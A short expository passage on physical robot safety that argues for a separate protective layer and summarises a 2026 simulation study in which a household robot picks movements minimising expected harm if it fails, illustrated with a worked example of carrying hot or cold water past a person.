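On present evidence, robots that can injure people need a separate protective layer. Showing that perception could replace it would require contact rates on physical robots close to those of rated equipment, and nobody appears to have published such rates. The case for relying on perception is stronger when a robot works closer to a person than the distance at which a protective layer would normally stop it, because the remaining limits on force and speed don't control how it holds a knife.

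Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, assume that a household robot will sometimes fail without warning, and have it choose movements that would do little harm if it failed. For each possible position, their method multiplies the probability that a failure would harm someone by the severity of the harm, and weighs the result against the disadvantage of a longer route.

Suppose a robot carries a bottle past someone in a hallway. If it fails with the bottle on the person's side, there is a 20% chance that the contents reach them, compared with 2% on the far side. If hot water has a severity of 10 and cold water a severity of 1, moving the bottle to the far side reduces the expected harm from 2 to 0.2 for hot water and from 0.2 to 0.02 for cold. If the drawbacks of moving the bottle amount to 0.5 on the same scale, the robot should do it for hot water but not for cold.

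Nguyen and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in simulation, and the robot still needs a rough estimate of where people are. But it doesn't have to detect its own failure, and a bottle on the far side leaves more room for error in that estimate.
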